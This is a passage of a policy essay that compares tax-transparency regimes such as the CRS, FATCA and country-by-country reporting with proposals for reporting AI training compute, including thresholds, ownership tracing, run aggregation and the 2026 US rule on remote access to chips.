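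If four listed owners each held 12% of a company, their combined 48% would not trigger the rule. The rule counts ownership, not control, so if a listed company ran a business in which it held a 49% stake, the exporter would get only a warning to look more closely. The exporter must also be able to find out who is on the list and what they own.

The most useful idea for compute reporting is how the affiliates rule treats missing information. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but can't determine how much, must obtain a licence before shipping. The delay gives the customer a reason to explain the stake, whereas a well-hidden owner may not appear in a CRS report at all. A compute provider could apply the affiliates rule's principle by refusing to start a large job until it had established who owned the customer.

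Nobody knows how well the rule works, because it was in force for only six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea (National Law Review, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). Shortly before the year ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. An ownership rule that one government can give up in a negotiation is a poor basis for an agreement that other governments must rely on.

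### Owning the developer and directing the run

In tax, the beneficial owner is the right person to find because that person owes the tax. An AI developer's owners, however, may have little to do with its training runs. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%. Both stakes are above 25%, but the foundation appointed the board. Tracing the stakes further leads to a listed company with millions of shareholders and a foundation with no owners. A bank applying the CRS method would end up naming a senior manager, who would be more useful than any shareholder to a regulator interested in the training run.

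Tracing ownership can also lead to the wrong company. Suppose a Norwegian research firm with reputable Norwegian owners trains a model under contract for a customer in another country, which supplies the data, pays for the work and takes the finished weights. The firm is the developer on paper, and it can answer every question on the ownership form truthfully without naming the customer that has the model.

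A compute report should therefore identify the ultimate parent, whoever directs the run, and whoever will receive the weights. The person directing the run can start and stop it and decides what the model learns from. The weights may go to someone other than that person or the parent, and there may be several recipients.

It is harder to verify who ordered a training run, paid for it, directed it and received the model than to verify a shareholding. The contract should name the customer, and the compute provider's bank knows who pays, though an intermediary can sign and pay on another's behalf. The provider can see which accounts gave instructions to the cluster. It may also notice the model's weights being copied out of the data centre. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill about two terabytes, which is large but not conspicuous in a busy data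 centre, and a recipient who uses the model remotely never has to download them.

The report should still have a separate field for the owner. Naming the owner gives a regulator someone to fine if the company that signed the contract has no money, and it can show that two apparently unrelated customers have the same owner. In the Norwegian example, though, a regulator given only the parent's name would look in the wrong country.

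### A much smaller pool of owners

Tax authorities have to find owners among more than 100 million reported accounts, most of them small and innocent. Large training runs are too expensive to be that common. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the 2,900 chips that can reach the European threshold in 100 days cost $87 million, and the 29,000 needed for the American threshold cost $870 million, excluding the building. A shell company can hide the buyer's name for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, but an $87 million order would still stand out.

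Few shell companies have a plausible reason to place a large order for AI chips. A seller could ask for audited accounts, a site visit and a meeting with the people who will run the chips, while a bank could not ask for any of these from every saver with €20,000.

More people could rent the chips than buy them. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 2,900 chips for 100 days would cost about $14 million, which many companies and quite a few individuals could afford. A customer could also split the order among ten shell companies, each renting 290 chips for $1.4 million, so that no single order stood out. If the shells named ten different people as their owners, a search of the register would not connect them. The compute provider might be able to connect them, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly, and the chips of ten unrelated customers would have no reason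 to do so.

The few buyers who did hide might also be better at hiding than most tax evaders. A saver with an undeclared account usually depends on a wealth manager and an off-the-shelf company. A government that wanted chips it was not allowed to buy could buy them through a real business with employees, and issue passports that would satisfy any identity check.

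## What the reporting rules leave out

Knowing who owns a company or an account helps a government only if the rules require a report. Tax reporting rules exempt small accounts, smaller multinationals, and some types of company and asset. Economists have good evidence that taxpayers changed their arrangements to qualify for some of these exemptions.

### Stopping short of €750 million

The CRS has no minimum balance for accounts that people hold in their own names, but a bank may leave out a company's account that already existed when the rules began and holds no more than $250,000. Bomare and Collin call this exemption one of the two main loopholes in the rules at the Isle of Man bank. It saves banks from tracing the owners of many small, old accounts, and it should matter less each year as those accounts close.

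The evidence is better for the much larger threshold that applies to multinationals. Under country-by-country reporting, which began in 2016, a multinational reports its revenue, profit, tax, staff and tangible property in each country to the tax authority where its ultimate parent is based. That authority passes the report to the other participating countries where the group operates. The reports are confidential. Officials use them to choose whom to audit, since a subsidiary with large profits and only three employees, for example, would stand out.

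A group has to file if its revenue in the previous year reached €750 million. *Could Country-by-Country Reporting Increase Profit Shifting?* (Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler, 2024) reports that only 16.5% of the multinationals in a large commercial database meet this threshold, but that they earn about 90% of all multinationals' profits. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) cites an estimate that companies of this size account for about 95% of the profits shifted to tax havens. The threshold therefore exempts about five in six multinationals but still covers most profits and most profit shifting.

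It also gives a company that expects revenue of €760 million a reason to end the year with €740 million. Hugger (2019), in *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, looked for companies that had done this. He compared the revenues of 8,542 companies in 2010–2014 with the revenues of the same companies in 2016–2018. If some were avoiding the rule, there should be too many just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. He measured it as:

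**excess = (share after − share before) / share before**

The share of companies with revenue between 90% and 100% of the reporting threshold rose from 2.76% to 3.11%, an excess of about 13%. The excess grew from 6% in 2016 to 21% in 2018, when this band contained about 50 more companies than the usual 235.

Ordinary growth could explain part of the increase just below the threshold, since many companies in the sample were already growing towards it, and the share just above it also rose slightly. But growth would not create the sudden drop that Hugger found at exactly €750 million. He also compared the later revenues with a smooth curve, a method that growth affects less, and found 28% more companies just below the threshold than the curve predicted. He found no such excess before the reform. In 2017, 31% of the companies in the band just below the threshold had been above it a year earlier,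 compared with 19% before the reform.

Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, found nothing significant in a similar test. Hugger (2024), in *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, thinks this may be because she examined a wider range of revenues. He also estimates that his sample contains about half of the relevant multinationals, so the true excess in 2018 may have been nearer 100 companies, which is still small compared with the roughly 7,000 groups that filed. But the companies that stayed below the threshold were disproportionately private companies and companies with low tax rates. The excess was about five times as large among private companies as among listed ones, and it was 20% among companies with low tax rates and 4% among the rest.

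### What the reports did to tax bills

Hugger found that tax as a share of profit rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 28.6%, among companies that had to file. The effect disappeared when he repeated the test with a hypothetical threshold twice as high, which suggests that the reporting rule caused it. Joshi found an increase of one to two points. By Hugger's calculation, tax payments should have risen by about 3.4%, but they did not rise compared with those of exempt companies. The reporting companies' revenue grew more slowly and they invested less. Some may also have saved up losses from earlier years to set against their profits.

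Doeleman and colleagues offer another reason why the gains were disappointing. Suppose a group shifts profits to the Cayman Islands from Germany, where taxes are high, and from Poland, where they are lower. Once officials can see the total profit in the Cayman Islands, a large total is more likely to bring a thorough audit, so the group has a reason to reduce it. It gives up the Polish part first because that part saves less tax, and it may even shift more out of Germany than before. In data on 50,128 subsidiaries, profitability rose in the lower-tax countries where a group operated and fell in the higher-tax ones.

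Hugger found that reporting had almost no effect on American companies' tax rates, probably because the US tax authority already had similar information. By analogy, a compute report would add little about a model its developer had already announced, but more about models that developers keep for their own use.

A FLOP threshold would probably cause more bunching than a revenue threshold, because a developer plans its training compute in advance and can stop a run on a chosen day, while a company cannot fully control its sales and loses money by turning customers away. The 29,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples reaches 9.9 × 10^25 operations on day 99 and passes the American threshold on day 100. A developer that stopped a day early would have almost the same model. If the tax pattern held, the developers with the most to lose from reporting would be the most likely to stop early.

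### Who decides that a company is active

Under the CRS, a company counts as active if less than half of its income is passive (interest, dividends, rent and so on) and less than half of its assets produce such income. Suppose a consultancy earns €600,000 in fees and €400,000 in dividends. Only 40% of its income is passive, so it passes the income test. But if it owns €1 million of equipment and €9 million of shares, 90% of its assets are passive, so the bank should report its owners.

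The rules exempt the owners of active companies because, in theory, a business with staff and premises is hard to move and therefore a poor vehicle for evasion. Parrinello explains that the customer declares which category the company belongs to, and bank staff check the declaration against what they know. A customer who wants to stay hidden benefits from having the company classed as active, and so does the bank, which has less work to do and keeps the client. The tax authority that loses money is in another country and does not see the company's accounts.

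Bomare and Collin point out that a bank does not report an active company at all if the company is based in the same country as the bank, or in a country outside the CRS. A genuine business could therefore avoid being reported by opening a subsidiary in the haven where it banks. Nobody has measured how much of the wealth held in the names of active companies is misclassified.

AI rules also rely on developers to classify their own work. A developer chooses whether to describe a job as training a new model, modifying an old one, running experiments or serving customers. A compute provider that cannot see the code has to rely on that description, much as a bank relies on its customers' descriptions of themselves.

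A 50% test would work badly here. A company with 100,000 chips could use 29,000 of them for a training run that crosses the American threshold and the other 71,000 to answer customers' questions. If the rules exempted companies that mainly serve finished models, it would be exempt. It would be safer to classify each large job separately and require a report whatever its purpose. The developer would still state the purpose, but would gain nothing from a false label because it would have to report the job to the regulator either way.

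### From bank accounts to London property

A tax evader can also exchange a reportable asset for one that the rules don't cover. The CRS covers financial assets but not property. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, tested whether people had moved money from financial assets into property, using the official record of property that foreign companies bought in England and Wales. The record lists more than 143,000 purchases between 2000 and 2020, over 90% of them by companies in tax havens.

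The record gives the company's name and country but not where its owner lives. Bomare and Le Guern Herry filled this gap with leaked files such as the Panama Papers, which showed that people from different regions favour different havens. Europeans often used companies in Luxembourg and Malta, while owners in Asia and Latin America mostly chose the British Virgin Islands. Some havens therefore served mainly residents of countries that joined the CRS early. Purchases by companies in these havens followed the same trend as purchases by companies in other havens for 14 years, then rose sharply in comparison after governments committed to the CRS.

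Bomare and Le Guern Herry could identify the owner for almost 4% of the purchases. Buyers from countries that had adopted the CRS increased their purchases more than other buyers did, and many of them lived in Britain. Those living in Britain had in effect moved their money back into the country, but the British tax authority did not learn who owned it.

Estimates of the amount that went into British property have risen. In 2022, Bomare and Le Guern Herry put it at £16–19 billion between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $25–30 billion at the time. They also calculated that 24–27% of the money leaving havens had gone into property worldwide. Parrinello gives newer figures of about $45 billion for the United Kingdom alone, or about 9% of the money that left. The two percentages are compatible because the first covers the world and the second a single country. The British amount is uncertain partly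 because the record gives a price for only 36% of purchases, so the value of the rest has to be estimated. *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*, the 2025 version of Bomare and Le Guern Herry's paper, still concludes that owners replaced financial assets with property.

### Thirteen years to add crypto-assets

Governments have since agreed to extend reporting to crypto-assets and property. Under the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, trading platforms and wallet providers identify their customers and report their transactions, as banks do for accounts. In a joint statement published by the US Treasury, governments said they intended to begin exchanging this information by 2027 so that recent gains in transparency would not be "gradually eroded".

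By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to the framework, according to Parrinello. They include most of the important crypto centres, but the OECD described implementation as "still in its early stages", according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Reporting Rules Committed to by 75 Countries, OECD Says* (2025). The OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) listed 52 due to exchange data by 2027. Switzerland was one of them, but it will now start in 2028. It approved a list of 57 partners only on 25 November 2026, according to Faridi's *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (2026). The Australian Treasury's *Crypto asset tax transparency* (2026) shows that Australia was still consulting on a draft law in October.

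Fewer countries had committed to the property agreement (26 by January 2026). It is also weaker, because governments pass on whatever ownership and income data they have readily available, rather than data that a bank or trading platform has reported on a standard form. The United Kingdom is joining, and the accountancy firm BDO, in *UK signs up to international agreement to exchange information on property transactions*, expects British officials to combine the new data with their own property and ownership registers. According to Parrinello, the first exchanges are expected in 2028, provided that countries pass the necessary laws.

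Even if these dates are met, reporting will start to cover crypto-assets 13 years after the CRS was adopted in 2014, and property at least 14 years after. The property gap was known early. Bomare and Le Guern Herry cite a detailed analysis of the CRS's loopholes from 2014. But each extension needed a new agreement and then new laws in dozens of countries. If an AI agreement took as long to amend, governments in 2026 would be working with definitions from 2013, five years before OpenAI's first GPT model.

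### Ability that a FLOP count misses

Developers can also gain ability in ways that a threshold for training compute does not capture. One is better methods, which let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. If efficiency doubles every d years, then after t years:

**compute needed = original compute / 2^(t/d)**

Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to train an equally capable model halves every year. A model that needs 10^25 operations today would need 1.25 × 10^24 in three years. Training it in 100 days would then take about 360 of the chips in the earlier examples, instead of 2,900, and the European threshold would no longer cover it. More ordinary models would also exceed the threshold as chips became cheaper. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss some of the capable ones.

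A second way is to train an existing model further. This can take far less compute than the original training and can change the model's behavior. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that such fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards. A third is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the smaller one 2 × 10^24, the smaller model's own training is below both thresholds, although its ability depends partly on the larger run.

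Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by having it work through a problem at greater length or produce many answers and select the best. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts. The laws he examines, including the EU's AI Act, set no threshold for the compute used to run a model.

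The importance of these gaps is disputed. Ansari reports that Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, considers the link between compute and risk too unstable for thresholds to work well. Others he cites defend thresholds as a practical tool that must be updated regularly and supplemented with tests of what models can do. Ansari himself considers a threshold a useful first filter but not a complete system. That seems right for compute reports, since a regulator has to decide whom to ask before it can test anything.

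### Which runs belong together

Tax rules already account for people who divide what they own to stay under a threshold. When a bank applies the $250,000 floor, it must add together any of a company's accounts that the bank's computer systems can link, for example by customer number. It does not count accounts at unrelated banks. The €750 million threshold is harder to avoid because it applies to the whole group's revenue. Moving sales between subsidiaries doesn't change that total, so a group has to shrink or break up to get below the threshold. Hugger mentions HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company that sold much of its business to Google in 2017. HTC's revenue fell from 233% of the threshold to 93%, though the company may have had other reasons for the sale.

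Developers can likewise divide work among sites or legal entities, so a compute threshold should apply to the whole corporate group. It should also cover all the training a model receives. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and later trains it further with 3 × 10^24. Neither run reaches the European threshold of 10^25, but together they use 1.1 × 10^25. Californian law adds a developer's later training to the original run, and the AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

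The rule should add together the compute of runs when one uses something another produced, such as weights or training data. Adding up all of a developer's runs would go too far. Twenty unrelated runs of 10^24 operations total 2 × 10^25, but no single model has benefited from more than a twentieth of that. The regulator would also need the power to combine runs that a developer had separated mainly to avoid reporting.

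Setting a rule is harder when the runs belong to different companies. A company that downloads and adapts a model may not know how much compute went into the original. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares thousands of small users, but it would miss a modification that used little compute to remove a model's safeguards. Distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, is harder still. If all of the teacher's compute counted towards the student's total, every small company that trained a product on a leading model's answers might have to report.

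### Four remedies compared

The remedies below could be combined. No government has tested them in an international system, so the comparison is inference.

| Remedy | What it would add | What it would still miss | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Smaller runs, and developers that stop just short of the present threshold | Compute spent in use | Many more developers would report |
| Adding related runs | Later training, and distillation if the rule includes it | Efficiency gains and compute spent in use | Light within one company, heavy between companies |
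| Reporting by chip capacity | Large sites, whatever they are used for | What the chips computed, and small sites | Light for each site, but many sites train nothing |
| Scheduled revision | Efficiency gains, if officials estimate them correctly | Anything that FLOP do not measure | Light for companies, heavier for governments |

Lowering the European threshold to 10^24 operations would cover any developer that could run 290 chips for 100 days. Many start-ups and some universities could afford the rental cost of about $1.4 million. Governments could limit the burden by asking only for a one-page notice at the lower level and keeping the expensive duties for larger runs. The CRS treats individuals' older accounts similarly. Banks report small ones too, but have to search more thoroughly when the balance exceeds $1 million. The regulator could also use the notices to see which developers had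 stopped just short of the higher threshold.

Reporting by chip capacity avoids arguments about what counts as training. A site's operator would report the number and type of its chips, regardless of whether they were training models or serving customers. To cover a site that could reach 10^25 operations in 100 days, the rule would have to start at 2,900 chips, about one thirty-fifth of the capacity at which President Biden's order required reports. Many ordinary cloud data centres would have to file, but each report would take little work because operators know how many chips they own. The figures would be most useful for deciding where to ask further questions.

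Scheduled revision would prevent the long delays seen in tax, where the €750 million threshold has not changed since 2015. The European Commission can already amend the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and an international agreement could give a technical committee the same power. Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder. A government that wants to know about every model above a certain level of ability has to lower it as methods improve, and accept a growing number of reports. A government that cares mainly about the most advanced models could raise it in step with the largest known run, for example to a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but models that had seemed dangerous a few years earlier would no longer have to be reported.

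A formula could change the threshold automatically, so governments would not have to negotiate every change. But small errors would add up. If the formula assumed that efficiency doubled every year when it doubled every two years, the threshold after four years would be a quarter of what it should be, and many harmless projects would have to report.

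## Moving money or computing to countries outside the system

Even well-chosen thresholds apply only in countries that have adopted them. A saver can move an account to a country that sends no reports, and a developer can rent chips there. The United States was an obvious place to look for such account moves after 2014, because it stayed outside the CRS.

### From the havens to the United States?

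The best-known evidence comes from *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018, revised 2020). The paper uses quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on what residents of EU and OECD countries held in foreign banks from the end of 2014 to September 2017.

Havens passed their CRS laws at different times. Gibraltar, for example, passed its law in October 2014 and Jersey in December 2015. Casi and colleagues checked whether deposits in a haven fell relative to deposits in non-havens after the haven passed its law. They compared deposits from the same country in the same quarter, so if a weak French economy shrank French deposits in Jersey and everywhere else, the drop would not be mistaken for an effect of Jersey's law.

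Deposits in havens fell by 11.9%, or about $46 billion. When Casi and colleagues left out EU countries, where the Savings Directive had already affected deposits, the fall was 27.9%.

They then compared the United States with other non-haven countries, before and after banks in most CRS countries had to start collecting data. Foreign deposits in the United States were 10.9%, or about $60 billion, higher afterwards. The rise was immediate and lasted through the end of the data.

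The first result is firmer than the second. Many havens passed laws on different dates, so a coincidence is unlikely to explain the fall. The second result rests on one country, and anything else that attracted foreign money to the United States in 2016 and 2017 would produce the same pattern. Interest rates could have done so, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in December 2015 while rates in much of Europe were near or below zero. The amounts also don't quite match, because even if all the money that left the havens went to the United States, another $14 billion must have come from elsewhere.

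The study period is also short, ending in September 2017, when governments first exchanged CRS data. The study therefore captures people who moved money because reporting was coming, but not what they did once tax authorities had the reports and began sending letters. Casi and colleagues also lacked the data to measure how much money depositors brought home. The later Danish study measured this and found that owners had brought home over 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden. This supports the finding that haven deposits fell and suggests that, at least among Danes, much of the fall was not relocation. It doesn't settle whether depositors from other countries chose the United States.

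A second study, by Hakelberg and Max Schaub in the journal *Regulation & Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about an earlier period. It compares what banks in havens and elsewhere owed to foreign customers before and after Congress passed FATCA in 2010. FATCA obliged other countries to weaken their bank secrecy for American customers, which made it harder for them to refuse information to anyone else. The United States gave up much less secrecy in return. Hakelberg summarizes the study in *The Redistributive Impact of Hypocrisy in International Taxation*, published by the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy and calls the United States a tax haven.

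According to Hakelberg, havens lost more of this money to the new reporting rules than to the 2008 financial crisis, while other countries gained rapidly from 2010 to 2014. The gap widened when the researchers included the United States among the other countries. He takes this as a sign of unusually large inflows to America. The summary gives no figures, and the inference is indirect. The American economy was also recovering faster than Europe's in those years, which could have attracted foreign money regardless of the reporting rules.

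### Buying a new country of residence

Depositors can also change which country receives the report without moving their money. Reporting under FATCA is based on citizenship, and more Americans renounced theirs after it passed, according to a 2020 study by Lisa De Simone and others that Casi and colleagues review. Reporting under the CRS is based on tax residence, which customers declare to the bank. Several countries grant citizenship in return for an investment or donation, and some of them, such as St Kitts and Nevis, have no personal income tax.

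Suppose a German with an account in Singapore buys a passport from St Kitts. The passport does not end her tax residence in Germany, but she can show it to her bank, give an address on the island and leave Germany off the tax residence form. If the bank believes her, Germany receives no information about the account.

This method would work even if every tax haven had joined the CRS, because it depends on what the bank believes about the customer, not on where the account is.

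### How good the remaining exits are

The tax reforms covered so far worked better when they left fewer ways around them. After 2009, havens signed treaties one at a time, and total haven deposits barely changed. The Savings Directive left out shell companies and many havens, and Johannesen found little sign of money returning home. The CRS covered nearly every important haven at once, and a large part of the hidden Danish money returned home. Partial coverage shifts some activity outside the system, and the amount depends on how attractive the remaining options are.

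Other things changed over the same years, including prosecutions and leaks from banks, so the whole pattern can't be attributed to coverage. But the pattern makes sense, because savers want their money to be safe as well as hidden. Few people would put their life savings in a country with shaky banks and unreliable courts just because it sends no reports. The United States has strong banks, reliable courts and the world's main currency, so its absence from the system probably matters more than that of dozens of poorer countries.

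Developers would also be selective about where they train a model, because they need thousands of working chips, a steady power supply and a contract they can enforce.

### Renting abroad and building abroad

Renting computing power abroad is almost as easy as moving a deposit. Engineers can stay in their own country and control the chips over the internet. A training dataset of 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in about 13 hours.

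The main obstacle to moving computing is limited capacity. A foreign bank can easily accept another million euros, but a data centre has a fixed number of chips, and other customers may already have booked them. If countries outside an agreement had 50,000 suitable chips available, only one developer at a time could rent the 29,000 needed to reach the American threshold in 100 days. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the rent would be about $139 million.

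Building a new site is much slower. The developer would need about $870 million for the same 29,000 chips, plus a building and a grid connection, which can take years. Under a new agreement, a limited amount of computing would therefore move to countries that had not joined at first, and more might follow as companies built there. Governments would at least have time to notice a new site and approach the host country before it opened, whereas savers can move money without such warning.

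A data centre is also harder to move than a deposit if the host country later joins the system. Depositors can move their money again, as some did after 2009. A data centre's owner could ship the chips elsewhere, but would have to abandon the building and power supply and leave the chips idle during the move.

A developer could also copy the citizenship buyers by moving its headquarters on paper. If a reporting duty depended on where the developer was based, it might register a new parent company in a country outside the agreement while its engineers stayed in the same office. Basing the duty on where managers and researchers actually work could make this harder, much as tax authorities consider where someone lives rather than which passport they hold.

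### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Computing has already moved across borders because of one set of rules, export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but for years it did not stop them from renting the same chips elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

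Chinese companies have used remote access to get around export controls on chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the AI company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import the chips.

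Much of this business went to Southeast Asia. Chinese demand has driven a data-centre boom there, especially in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which relies on *Financial Times* reporting. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Some of that investment was for customers outside China, but it shows how fast a country can add capacity when customers want it.

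This experience probably overstates how much computing would move to avoid a reporting duty. Chinese developers went abroad because they could not legally buy the chips at home. A developer that only had to file a form would gain much less by leaving, unless the form led to expensive safety requirements or the developer had something to hide.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The United States now restricts these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November, and the rule took effect on publication on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment.

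Its first part applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau decides each application case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. One that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

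Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that American export rules use for chips:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number**

The chip in the earlier examples performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 16,000 and the threshold is 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, about a quarter of the European threshold. The threshold would be 375 chips if each were twice as fast.

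TPP measures how fast the chips could run, not how long a customer rents them, so a customer just below the limit could still pass 10^25 operations in about 13 months. A customer might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. However, the rule counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources and work as a unified whole, so connecting the sites to train a single model could make the rule apply. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping these customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

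The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that reports are filed. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. This is a form of third-party reporting, although the reports go only to the American government.

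A list of five countries invites the kind of relocation that followed the 2009 treaties, because a buyer could turn to a sixth. The bureau can add countries, but only after it notices the move. The worldwide part of the rule should be harder to avoid by relocating, since it depends on who the customer is. However, the rule deals with chips sent to overseas data centres, so a Chinese company renting in the United States appears to fall outside it. A bill that the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 would let the bureau control foreigners' remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

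### Objections and first effects

Cloud companies complain that they do not know how to comply. TechSpot reports that an executive at one told the *Financial Times* that no one knew how to apply for the licence while the 90 days were running out, and that the rule was causing "sheer chaos in the region". The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the agency handling the licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This may have added to the confusion.

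The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before the deadline of 19 January 2027. It also sees grounds to contest the bureau's statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would object to being told that it might have broken the law.

The governments concerned have been more accommodating. Malaysia said its data centres must comply, CNA reported, though analysts expect closer scrutiny to slow the industry's growth. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

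The rule had an effect within a week. By 26 November, Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, had told buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. TechSpot also reports that some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a plan by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and nobody knew whether Nvidia's stoppage was temporary.

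They show that the rule has disrupted new construction, but not how much Chinese developers have lost, because data centres in the region still have the chips they received earlier and have until February to obtain licences. After the CRS, economists could see from deposit statistics that $46 billion had left the havens. There are no equivalent statistics for computing, so if training that used 20,000 rented chips moved from Malaysia to a country outside the five, no public record would show it.

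### What denial does to reporting

An export control and a reporting regime can use the same definitions and require the same documents, but they have different purposes. Under the CRS, a German may keep her account in Singapore as long as the German tax authority knows about it. An export control is meant to stop some customers from getting chips at all. This difference affects how much a compute provider loses by being honest.

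Suppose a provider rents 2,900 chips to a developer for 100 days and makes a profit of $4 million. If the law only requires a report, reporting costs the provider, say, $50,000 in paperwork. With a 5% chance of being caught, any fine above $1 million makes hiding the rental more expensive on average than reporting it. If a report would lead the government to forbid the rental, reporting costs the provider the whole $4 million, and the fine has to exceed $80 million to deter hiding it. The prospect of a ban also gives the developer more reason to use a front company, and the provider less reason to look closely at who owns it.

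The reports that do arrive would then mostly be about customers the government would have allowed anyway. A tax authority would have the same problem if it confiscated every foreign account it learnt about. The French disclosure programme attracted people by letting them keep most of their money.

Host governments would face a similar choice. If Malaysia joined a compute exchange with the United States, a report that a Chinese developer had rented 2,000 chips could be evidence against a Malaysian data centre that lacked a licence. Malaysian officials might then prefer vague or late reports. China would have even less reason to join an exchange that helped the United States decide which Chinese companies to cut off. Tax agreements address a milder version of this worry by restricting how governments may use the data, and a compute agreement could bar members from using reports in export-control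 cases. But a government that believed a report revealed a threat to its security would be under great pressure to break that rule.

Denying licences can also encourage reporting, if providers can avoid denial by reporting. American companies can already receive chips in the five countries without a licence because their suppliers report the shipments. Since the bureau considers applications for Chinese customers case by case, it could in principle approve some rentals on condition that the provider reported the training compute of each large run. A provider could then keep its customer by reporting honestly, and would risk losing its chips if it didn't. The bureau would also receive the licence application before the provider received the chips, which is much earlier than anything in the CRS timetable. There is no sign so far that the bureau intends to use licences this way.

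If it refuses most applications instead, Chinese developers will have to train more of their models at home. TechSpot reports that China's leading laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia's processors for their flagship models, although the Chinese government is pressing them to use domestic chips. When a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, the Malaysian provider has a record that another government might one day persuade Malaysia to share. If the company trains the same model on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre, no provider outside China will have a record.

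## Making non-participation costly: withholding, blacklists and the minimum tax

Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands earned money from bank secrecy for decades, and joining a reporting system brought them no benefit worth as much. All three now send account data abroad every year because larger countries made staying out more expensive than joining.

### Thirty per cent of American payments

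Under FATCA, a foreign bank or fund that refuses to report its American customers loses 30% of the interest, dividends and similar income it receives from the United States. The payer withholds this money and sends it to the US tax authority. Withholding began in July 2014 and applies to the bank's own investments and to those it holds for clients, including clients who aren't American.

Suppose a Swiss bank and its clients own $1 billion of American bonds that pay 4% interest. If the bank refuses to report, it and its clients lose $12 million a year. If the bank also holds $100 million for Americans who want to stay hidden, and charges them 1% a year, it earns $1 million a year from them. The bank would do better to report these customers or close their accounts.

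The United States needed no other government's consent for this because the payments started in America. Banks that complied also had to withhold from American payments they passed on to banks that had refused, which made the refusing banks troublesome to deal with.

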